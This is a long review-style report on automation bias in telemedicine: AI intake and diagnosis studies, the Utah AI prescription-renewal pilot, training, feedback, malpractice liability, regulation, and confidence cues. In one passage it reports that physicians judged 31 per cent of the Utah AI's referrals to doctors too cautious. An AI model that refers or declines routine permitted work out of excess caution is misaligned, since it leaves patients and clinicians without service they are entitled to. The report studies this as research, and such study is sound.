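The AI in this trial is now old, but the problem it was meant to solve remains. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review from November 2025, reports that AI-assisted dispatch is in use around the world and that dispatchers still miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call.

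The dispatchers seem to have done the opposite of the physicians in Biro's study, who sent faulty drafts to patients. This may be because both groups did what took the least effort. A physician can accept a drafted reply with a click, but a dispatcher who accepts an alert has to start a full emergency response. If this is right, the same remote clinician could over-rely on an AI that drafts messages and under-rely on one that interrupts with warnings.

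### Reviewing a visit that an AI has led

In the experiment by Vedadi and colleagues, 20 experienced primary care physicians reviewed text interviews and draft messages for 60 scenarios played by actors. Each scenario had three versions, in which the interviewer was the AI, an early-career physician, or a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The reviewers did not know which interviewer they were checking.

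They approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3 per cent of scenarios. The rate was the same for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80 per cent for the early-career physicians. The reviewers did not know when they were checking an AI, so these rates may not hold in a clinic where they do know.

The reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit the plan in half of the AI's cases, more often than for any other part. They added tests or more urgent care, shortened the AI's long notes, and corrected details that it had invented or got wrong. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers corrected such details consistently, which is good evidence that review can catch errors when the transcript contradicts the note.

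But independent physicians judged that the edits improved the AI's diagnoses in 6.7 per cent of its scenarios and made them worse in 21.7 per cent. They also judged that in 43.3 per cent of scenarios the reviewer had not edited the message to the patient appropriately.

Reviewers who replaced a good diagnosis with a worse one seem to have under-relied on the AI. The inappropriately edited messages are harder to classify, because they could include errors the reviewer left in as well as harmful changes. The AI's leading diagnosis was right in about 82 per cent of scenarios, so edits had more opportunity to do harm than good. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that the reviewers had no special training for the task, and that reviewers and raters may have imagined clinics with different tests available.

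Reviewing the AI's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the human interviewers' notes, probably because the AI wrote more. The reviewers found the work demanding, but it took less time than a full consultation. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated 24 AI-drafted reports about as good as their own but reported no clear time savings, because they still had to verify everything. The study was tiny, but it suggests that a service should be suspicious if its clinicians review AI drafts very quickly.

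### A first test with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a related Google system with 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic in 2025. Patients chatted with the AI up to five days before an urgent care visit, which took place in person or remotely. The clinician seeing them could then read a transcript and summary, which included a list of possible diagnoses.

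A physician watched every chat live and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards, a safeguard few ordinary clinics could afford. These supervisors never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. Brodeur and colleagues report that a supervisor clarified or corrected something on three occasions, although Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six.

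Unlike Zeltzer and colleagues, the Boston researchers asked clinicians whether they had read the AI's output. In 16 of 60 completed surveys, the clinician had not had a chance to read it, perhaps partly because staff had to send the transcripts by email. In 57 per cent of the other 44, clinicians thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. The survey doesn't show whether the changes were improvements.

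Clinicians had many chances to over-rely on the AI, because its leading diagnosis matched the final one in only 55 of 98 cases, although its full list included the final diagnosis in 88. Brodeur and colleagues don't report how often clinicians accepted a wrong leading diagnosis, but the supervising physicians warned about over-reliance and about settling on the AI's diagnosis too early.

Over-reliance could also have made the AI look more accurate than it was. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement, with no test to confirm it. The researchers who took these diagnoses from the records did not see the AI's list, but the clinicians who wrote the records may have seen it. If a clinician accepted a wrong diagnosis from the AI and the patient then recovered, the researchers would have counted the AI as right. The AI scored somewhat higher in the cases without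 a confirming test, which fits this explanation, but those cases may also have been simpler.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further and is testing an AI that renews prescriptions. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that patients choose a medicine they have taken before and answer clinical questions. Physicians check the AI's decisions at first, but the state plans to eventually let it work alone, except when it refers a case to a doctor.

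TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the remaining 9 per cent, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31 per cent of those referrals too cautious.

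These figures are agreement rates, so they can't show whether physicians caught unsafe renewals. The physicians also based their judgements on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine that interacts with the one being renewed, both the AI and the physician could have approved a dangerous renewal, and the state would have recorded it as agreement. Agreement rates would therefore be a poor basis for deciding that the AI no longer needs a reviewer.

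Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewals require a clinician to reassess the patient. The state has instead widened its testing. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that, by October 2026, three other companies also had pilots and two large health systems had signed on.

### Checking an AI against its own history

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases as the first for the same reasons. The paper is about AI as a check on clinicians, but the argument applies equally to clinicians who check an AI. A physician who knows only what the AI learned from the patient is likely to fail in cases where the AI did not ask the right questions.

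The design of the interview can make this worse. The system in Boston chooses its questions partly based on the diagnoses it is already considering. Suppose a man reports a burning feeling in his chest and the AI suspects acid reflux. It asks about spicy food and whether the feeling is worse after meals, but not whether it comes on when he climbs stairs, which could point to heart disease. The transcript contains good evidence for reflux and none for heart disease, so a physician who reads all of it could reasonably agree with the AI.

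Physicians' questions also follow their suspicions, so they can make the same mistake when they interview a patient themselves. But a physician who starts to have doubts during a conversation can ask about something else, while one who reads the transcript the next day has to contact the patient again. The reviewers in Vedadi and colleagues' experiment could request a follow-up consultation, but they complained that they had too few ways to reach the patient directly.

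In one of Vedadi and colleagues' cases, the AI's note omitted pain in the upper right abdomen, so the AI treated inflammation of the gallbladder as less likely. The Boston system summarises its understanding for the patient and asks for corrections, which should prevent some errors of this kind.

Patients may also tell an AI less than they would tell a doctor. *Study Reveals Dangerous Flaw in AI Symptom Checkers* (Bartsch, 2026) describes an experiment led by researchers at the University of Würzburg. They asked 500 people to write simulated reports about an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, telling them that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. Reports for the chatbot averaged 228.7 characters, compared with 255.6 for the doctor, and were less useful for judging urgency. Participants who really had the symptoms showed the same pattern.

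Even a difference of 27 characters can leave out an important symptom. "And my neck feels stiff" is only 23 characters, and a stiff neck in someone with a headache could be a sign of meningitis. A physician who later reads the report can't know that the patient left the symptom out.

The effect may be smaller in AI intake than in this experiment. An AI that asks 25 questions can draw out details that a patient omits at first, and the Würzburg team recommends follow-up questions. Patients who know that a doctor will read the transcript may also give more detail.

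AI systems that speak to patients may have more trouble taking a medical history than making a diagnosis. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports 120 simulated telehealth visits, some led by an AI that used voice and video. The AI scored 73 per cent for its list of possible diagnoses, compared with 84 per cent for primary care physicians. Taking a thorough past medical history was among the areas where it fell furthest behind. A physician who reviewed such a visit might therefore see a plausible diagnosis based on too little information.

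A live call after the intake lets the clinician gather independent evidence. Zeltzer and colleagues' panel sometimes preferred the physician's decision to the AI's because the patient had said something different on video or the physician could see that the AI's diagnosis was wrong. In Boston, clinicians said the AI had changed their visits from gathering information to verifying it. This could save time safely if they still asked open questions, but if they only asked the patient to confirm the summary, they would probably miss whatever the AI had missed.

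The patient may not be a fully independent source either. The Boston system told patients about possible diagnoses before their visit, and clinicians noticed that these patients arrived with well-organised accounts of their symptoms. If the man with the burning chest has read that he probably has reflux, he might describe his meals in detail and not mention the stairs. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens, but if it does, it would weaken one of the main advantages of a live call.

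### The patient's own reliance

Patients can also over-rely on AI, and a clinician's involvement could reduce or increase this. The Boston patients' attitudes to AI became more favourable after the chat and stayed so after they saw the clinician.

A small experiment from the early days of ChatGPT suggests that even brief contact with a clinician can increase trust. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration for Decision Support in Telemedicine*, Harari, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) asked 20 students without medical training to resuscitate a virtual patient shown through an augmented reality headset. All of them could ask ChatGPT for help, and half could also speak for one minute to a remote clinician who had access to their ChatGPT conversation.

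Students who spoke to the clinician rated their trust at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for those who had only ChatGPT. They also found the support more useful, and their heart-rate measurements suggested less mental strain.

Harari and colleagues did not measure whether the advice was right or how well the students performed the resuscitation. The extra trust would have been justified if the clinician had corrected ChatGPT's mistakes. But a clinician with one minute to talk has little time to read a conversation closely. A patient who hears a doctor's voice may also assume the doctor has checked everything the AI wrote.

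## Do training, feedback and legal responsibility help?

Training can make people less likely to follow wrong automated advice, but the best evidence comes from students running simulated machines, and the training left some kinds of error unchanged. Clinical experience may be a poor substitute for training, since physicians in two experiments from 2026 kept believing an AI's labels while their patients' outcomes contradicted them. Holding people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results, and malpractice law may even encourage doctors to agree with AI. None of these studies took place in telemedicine.

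### General lessons on AI

A clinic can easily teach its staff what AI can and can't do in general, but there is very little evidence that this reduces over-reliance. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then worked on a diagnostic case with a chatbot, ranking the possible diagnoses before and after using it.

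Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. The weakest students gained the most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than the unchanged students did. They seem to have known that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change had made them more accurate.

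The pilot had no group without the lecture, so it can't show whether the lecture helped. Twenty-six students got worse, but without the lecture that number might have been the same or higher. Everyone in the Lahore trial also received training, so that trial can't show whether training helped either.

### Warnings about automation bias

Skitka compared different kinds of training in a second experiment with her simulated flying task. The 144 students again had an aid that gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. She told some students that they could check its instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they must. A third group also had to check every instruction, but first learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

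Students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for students who were only ordered to check and 3.84 for those who only knew they could check. The lesson made a statistically significant difference, but the order to check and the addition of the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction did not.

The lesson had no measurable effect on omission errors. Across all the groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. One possible reason is that a missing alert, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people nothing to check. A doctor who has had a similar lesson might double-check an AI's diagnosis but still not think of a question that the AI failed to ask the patient.

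Even after the lesson, students followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. Skitka tested them in the same session, so the effect might have faded within days. Her results also don't show whether the lesson made students ignore more of the aid's correct instructions, which would matter in a clinic where the AI is usually right.

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". But a reduction of about a third in commission errors would still be valuable if it also occurred among clinicians and lasted.

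### Practice with a system that fails

Trainees can also experience a system's failures before they have to rely on it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking to reveal readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

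The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for half of them. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each training unit how well they had detected the faults.

In the main test, which lasted 100 minutes, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent overlooked this fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in training.

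The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with faults the aid missed had made students watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault, but not more sceptical of its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look harder for faults when the aid reported none.

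Training for remote clinicians may therefore need to cover every important kind of AI failure. A doctor who has practised finding false statements in drafted replies might still accept a "routine" label on an urgent message, or an intake summary that omits chest pain because the AI didn't ask about it.

Practice may also do little for people who check the advice and still follow it when it is wrong. About 80 per cent of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not looked at all the readings they needed, but the rest had. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish between checking incompletely, discounting contradictory evidence, and looking at that evidence without taking it in. Showing trainees that the system can fail gives them a reason to check more, but it doesn't necessarily make them better at interpreting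 what they find.

These results come from only 23 students, who each saw one wrong diagnosis and took the test on the same day as the training. Someone who saw two failures in training might well stop checking again after six months of working with an accurate AI.

Gaube and colleagues similarly suggested that clinicians work through a library of cases chosen to show a system's strengths and weaknesses. They called the library's design an open question. Including the strengths seems important, because a clinician who practises only on failures may learn to distrust the AI in general. A remote clinic could build such a library from old messages and photographs with known outcomes, including some where the AI was right and most clinicians were wrong.

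### Can clinicians learn from outcomes?

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used two online experiments with 223 physicians to test whether they would discover an AI's weaknesses simply by using it. Each physician imagined treating a rare, fictitious disease with an unproven medicine. An AI had labelled 30 of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to the medicine and the others as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the medicine, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

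The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the medicine and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without the medicine, so it had no effect. After the last patient, the physicians rated the medicine's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
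| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld a useful medicine from about 13 of the 30 patients with the "low" label. If those patients had received it, about seven more of them would have recovered.

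Only the 105 physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable", even though the labels had no value. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable were not noticeably more influenced by the labels in their treatment decisions.

The physicians' decisions helped hide the AI's mistake. In the first experiment, they gave the medicine to more of the patients with the "high" label, so more of those patients recovered, about 19 of 30 compared with 14 of 30 in the other group. A physician who counted all recoveries would have thought the labels were right. To discover the error, the physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group.

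That can't fully explain the second experiment, where patients recovered equally often in both groups. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people overestimate a treatment when they use it often and patients often recover. Treatment and recovery occurred together about 16 times in the "high" group and eight times in the "low" group, and the physicians may have noticed this.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it might have been reasonable for the physicians to trust the labels. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and nobody had told them that the AI was experimental. The first experiment also gave them limited evidence against the labels. The average physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, so the recovery rates could easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance. Trusting the labels is harder to justify in the second experiment,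 because the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw most of them recover, which strongly suggested that the medicine did little.

The effect may have more to do with labels in general than with AI. Neither experiment included a group that saw the same labels from a human expert. In an earlier pair of experiments, the researchers found the same pattern among members of the public without explicitly saying the labels came from an AI. The doctors' task was also much simpler than real care, and the researchers relied on participants' own reports that they were doctors.

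Feedback seems to have worked better when it directly showed whether the advice was right. Groh's physicians, who saw the correct diagnosis after each photograph, accepted identical suggestions less often from the weaker AI than from the stronger one. Bahner's students were told which faults they had missed. Vinas's physicians had to work out from a series of recoveries whether the AI was wrong, and they mostly failed to. These tasks differ in many other ways, but a clinic that wants its staff to learn from experience should probably tell them when the AI was wrong rather than expect them to notice.

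Clinicians in remote care may have even less to learn from than Vinas's physicians, who saw every patient's outcome within seconds. The outcomes that remote doctors do see may also be misleading. If an AI wrongly recommends an in-person visit, the examination will probably reveal the false alarm. But if it wrongly recommends staying at home, the patient may end up in an emergency department that doesn't inform the doctor. The doctor could then come to think the AI is too cautious, when its most dangerous errors come from too little caution. A service could check how likely this is by counting how many of the patients it advised to stay at home have any later entry in their records.

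### Does accountability make people check?

People might check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more omission and commission errors. However, they reported this feeling after the task, so they may have been describing how they had used the aid rather than why they used it that way.

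Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) used accountability as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people made fewer errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

In *Automation bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully. Pilots may already feel so responsible for their aircraft that a researcher's questions add little. The same is probably true of doctors, who already answer to their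 patients, employers and licensing boards.

Accountability may also matter more when the advice is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only when they were not accountable for their performance. It is unclear whether accountability would help with a medical AI that is right 95 per cent of the time.

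What people are accountable for probably matters too. In the experiment from 2000, accountability for accuracy reduced errors. A telemedicine company that tracks how many messages its doctors answer per hour, but seldom reviews the answers, makes them accountable mainly for speed, which could easily lead them to check the AI's advice less.

### How malpractice law could discourage disagreement

The threat of a lawsuit is a much stronger form of accountability than an interview with a researcher. It could make doctors more careful, but it could also make them reluctant to disagree with an AI.

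Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding on a patient's brain scan. The researchers, led by Michael Bernstein, varied what the jurors were told about an AI that had examined the same scan.

| What jurors read | Jurors who sided with the patient |
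|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | About 73% |

In the other case, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that 78.7 per cent of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

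The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. Jurors had some reason to be harsher when the AI had found the problem, since a warning gives a doctor more cause to look again. But they saw only a warning that turned out to be right, and jurors at a trial learn little about how many false alarms the doctor had correctly dismissed.

If an AI marks 100 patients' messages as urgent and only ten are, a careful doctor might correctly dismiss the 90 false alarms but also dismiss one real emergency. The 90 correct decisions would spare patients unnecessary visits but are very unlikely to come up in court. The one mistake might, and jurors would learn that the AI had warned the doctor. Asking all 100 patients to come in would be legally safer for the doctor but worse for most patients.

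Bernstein warns about this kind of "defensive medicine" in Bettelheim's article. His colleague Grayson Baird argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too serious.

The pressure would apply mainly to the AI's warnings, because a doctor who orders a test despite an all-clear runs little legal risk. Some pressure to take warnings seriously could be useful, given that dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial gained so little from correct alerts. But jurors were somewhat more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist than when there was no AI. If that difference is real, an AI's all-clear gives doctors slightly less legal reason to look for problems the AI missed.

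An earlier survey of 2,000 American adults had similar results. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors who follow an AI's advice to give nonstandard treatment may be safer from lawsuits than many people assume.

The mock-jury experiments show how members of the public judge doctors in short written cases, whereas real juries hear evidence from both sides and discuss it. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. More importantly, the experiments did not test whether fear of a lawsuit makes doctors defer to AI more. This effect is plausible, but its size is unknown.

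Some changes might reduce the pressure. Telling jurors about the AI's error rate made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. The Penn State article also describes a newer experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered the brain-bleed case. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it, nearly 75 per cent decided that he or she had not met the duty of care. This fell to 53 per cent when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist was wrong in both versions, so the extra reading took time and gave legal protection but didn't help the patient.

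Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association wants new laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than the companies that sell the AI. A shield might therefore seem fair, but it could encourage doctors to defer to AI if it protected those who followed faulty advice and not those who disagreed with correct advice. The association also wants companies to disclose how well their products perform, which could help doctors explain in court why they disagreed with the AI.

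### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them (which the Act calls automation bias), and override their output. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved their start to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

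A duty to make users aware of automation bias is sensible, but it may not improve their decisions. Bahner and colleagues warned every student that the aid could fail, yet 80 per cent of those who received only the warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed. But Skitka's lesson, which described the two errors and how to avoid them, reduced commission errors. A company that wants to do more than comply with the rule should therefore test whether its warnings or training change what clinicians do when the AI is wrong.

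Full authority to override an AI may also help less than it seems, because a doctor can still hesitate to reject its advice out of concern for how the disagreement would look in court.

US law exempts some software for clinicians from medical device rules if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so do not have to rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on decision support applies this test. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the exemption is more relevant to advice based on messages and records than to advice based on photographs.

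Over-reliance depends on what clinicians actually review, and this test covers only what they are able to review. The students in Bahner's study could reveal every reading they needed with a few clicks, but most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis hadn't revealed them all. In AI intake, even a physician who reads the whole transcript can't review information the AI never asked for.

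## Do confidence cues and explanations help?

Showing clinicians how far to trust each piece of AI advice seems to improve their diagnoses. However, the main evidence is a single trial with written cases, in which half the advice was wrong. Where wrong advice is rare, most warnings would be false alarms. The evidence on explanations is more mixed, and some formats may make wrong advice more persuasive. None of the experiments below involved remote consultations.

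### A traffic light for AI advice

After their first Lahore trial, Qazi and colleagues tested a confidence cue in a second randomised trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six vignettes and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a "nudge", a change to the screen that steers people's attention without restricting their choices.

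The nudge had two parts, both shown when a physician opened the panel containing the AI's recommendation. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test cases, to remind the physician that it makes mistakes. The recommendation appeared below, with a percentage and a red, orange or green light specific to the case.

The researchers set the colour of the light by having three LLMs rate their confidence in the recommendation and averaging the ratings. According to the trial's registry entry, Qazi and colleagues planned to show red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at or above that accuracy but under 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent. If the benchmark accuracy were 85 per cent, for example, an average of 80 would produce a red light and an average of 95 an orange one. Green lights are probably rare, because all three ratings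 must be 100 per cent.

A red light gives the physician a reason to recheck the vignette for findings that don't fit the recommendation. Without the light, a physician with 75 minutes for six cases has to guess which recommendations to check most carefully.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the first Lahore trial, physicians whose advice contained errors scored 14.0 points lower than those with error-free advice. If errors lowered scores by a similar amount in the second trial, the nudge offset about half of that loss. But the confidence interval ranges from a very small benefit to a large one.

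The nudge may have had a larger effect on the physicians who saw it. If about 70 per cent opened the panel, the same share that consulted ChatGPT in the first trial, and the nudge had no effect on the rest, the average gain among those who opened it was about 11 points.

The trial is reported in a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. However, Qazi and colleagues wrote their protocol in December 2025, about three weeks before the first physician enrolled, so they are less likely to have chosen their main measure to suit the results. They recruited 72 participants, while the target listed on Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces trial registrations, was 50. A larger sample is usually better, unless researchers extend a trial because early results look promising, and there is no sign that this happened here.

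### Did physicians reject more of the wrong advice?

According to its registry entry, the trial's main objective was to improve physicians' performance on the vignettes with wrong advice. However, the abstract gives only the average across all six vignettes, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from those vignettes or whether physicians also followed right advice less often.

This makes a big difference to whether a clinic should adopt the nudge. Here are three ways to get an average gain of about 7.6 points, and what each would mean for a clinic whose AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases:

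| Change on wrong-advice cases | Change on right-advice cases | Average in the trial (half wrong) | Average in the clinic (10% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +20 | −5 | +7.5 | −2.5 |

In the last row, the nudge makes physicians much better at catching errors but also makes them doubt some good advice. The trial would show a sizable gain because half its recommendations were wrong. In a clinic, the nudge would lower the average score if fewer than one in five recommendations were wrong. It could still be worth using if the errors it prevented were more dangerous than the ones it caused.

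Physicians may also have accepted right advice more readily when they saw a high percentage next to it, as in the first row. The nudge would then have reduced under-reliance as well. Qazi and colleagues say they will release the participants' data when a journal publishes the trial, and anyone could then compare the two kinds of vignette.

### Can the cue be trusted?

The trial didn't test the two parts of the nudge separately, so it's unclear which of them helped. The benchmark figure seems less likely to have helped. Only half the recommendations in the trial were right, so if ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy was well above 50 per cent, the figure overstated how reliable the advice was. Skitka's first experiment also gives reason to doubt that a general accuracy figure helps much. The light is more useful in principle because it can indicate which cases to check.

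The light depends on LLMs detecting bad advice, which was probably easier in the trial than it would be in practice because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. An LLM that would have diagnosed the case correctly has a good chance of detecting an altered diagnosis. In practice, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, and it may well repeat them when asked to rate the advice.

In the registry entry, Qazi and colleagues list the three raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. If they kept to that plan, one of the raters was the model that had supplied the advice. They averaged the ratings so that one model's misplaced confidence would matter less, but averaging helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose a patient's message leaves out a recent flight, and all three models therefore rate a strained calf as very likely. The average will be high, and the physician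 will see a reassuring colour next to advice that misses a blood clot.

Other developers are trying to base flags on more than one kind of evidence. Tundra Space's *Scalable Clinical Oversight of Large Language Models Via Uncertainty Triangulation* lists a planned trial by China's National Center for Cardiovascular Diseases. The system combines disagreement between models, inconsistency when a model repeats the task, and criticism of the model's reasoning. It sends clinicians only the diagnoses that look unreliable. The trial will test whether this saves clinicians time without making diagnoses of coronary heart disease less accurate. The combination could catch errors that a simple average misses, although a mistake that every model repeats would still look like consensus.

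### Most flags are false when errors are rare

Even a good confidence cue produces mostly false alarms if the AI is seldom wrong. Suppose a cue flags 80 per cent of wrong advice and 20 per cent of correct advice. If the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 consultations, the cue flags 40 of the 50 errors, but also 190 of the 950 cases where the advice is correct. So 190 of its 230 flags, or 83 per cent, are false alarms.

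The same cue looks very different at other error rates:

| Wrong advice per 1,000 | Errors flagged | Right advice flagged | Share of flags that are false | Errors not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (as in the Lahore trial) | 400 | 100 | 20% | 100 |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 69% | 20 |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 83% | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 96% | 2 |

In a trial where half the advice is wrong, clinicians who check a flagged case usually find a mistake, so they learn to take flags seriously. In a clinic where 5 per cent of the advice is wrong, they would find a mistake in about one check in six. The effect seen in the trial could therefore fade in a clinic even if the cue worked just as well. In the Copenhagen dispatch trial, most alerts were false, and they had hardly any effect.

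Flags can be useful even when most of them are false. If 5 per cent of the AI's advice is wrong, a clinician who carefully checks the 230 flagged cases out of 1,000 sees four-fifths of the errors while reviewing less than a quarter of the cases. A flagged recommendation is about 13 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. If each check takes 30 seconds, the false flags add about an hour and a half of work in total, which many clinics would accept.

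The bigger risk is that clinicians treat a flag as proof that the advice is wrong instead of a reason to check it. If the flags lead them to correct half of the 40 flagged errors but also to abandon a tenth of the 190 pieces of good advice, they gain 20 right answers and lose 19. Clinicians may also check unflagged advice less, and so miss more of the ten unflagged errors. Those ten could be the hardest to catch if they went unflagged because several models made the same mistake.

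When the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a cue that catches 80 per cent of errors must flag no more than about 4 per cent of correct advice for at least half its flags to be true. When the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the limit falls to about 0.8 per cent. So the better the AI becomes, the more accurate the cue has to be to keep clinicians' attention. A clinic could instead reserve flags for advice that would be dangerous if wrong, such as telling a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Each true flag would then matter more, though more of the flags might be false.

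### Explanations and a biased model

Clinicians can use a confidence cue to decide when to doubt AI advice, and an explanation of the AI's reasons should help them judge the advice for themselves. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on LLM second opinions, describes a randomised vignette experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help. Systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. This seems to be the 2023 experiment that AuntMinnieEurope reported.

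One common visual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. This might fail because it only shows the doctor where to look. If the map highlights the bottom of one lung, the doctor still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia or fluid. The highlighted area will often contain something visible, which could make a wrong answer more convincing.

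*AI Consilium* also describes work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

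A more recent experiment suggests that the format of an explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older LLM: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

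| | Accuracy compared with no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it and its explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 75% | 30.6% |
| List of five | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 65% for the first item | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30.4% |

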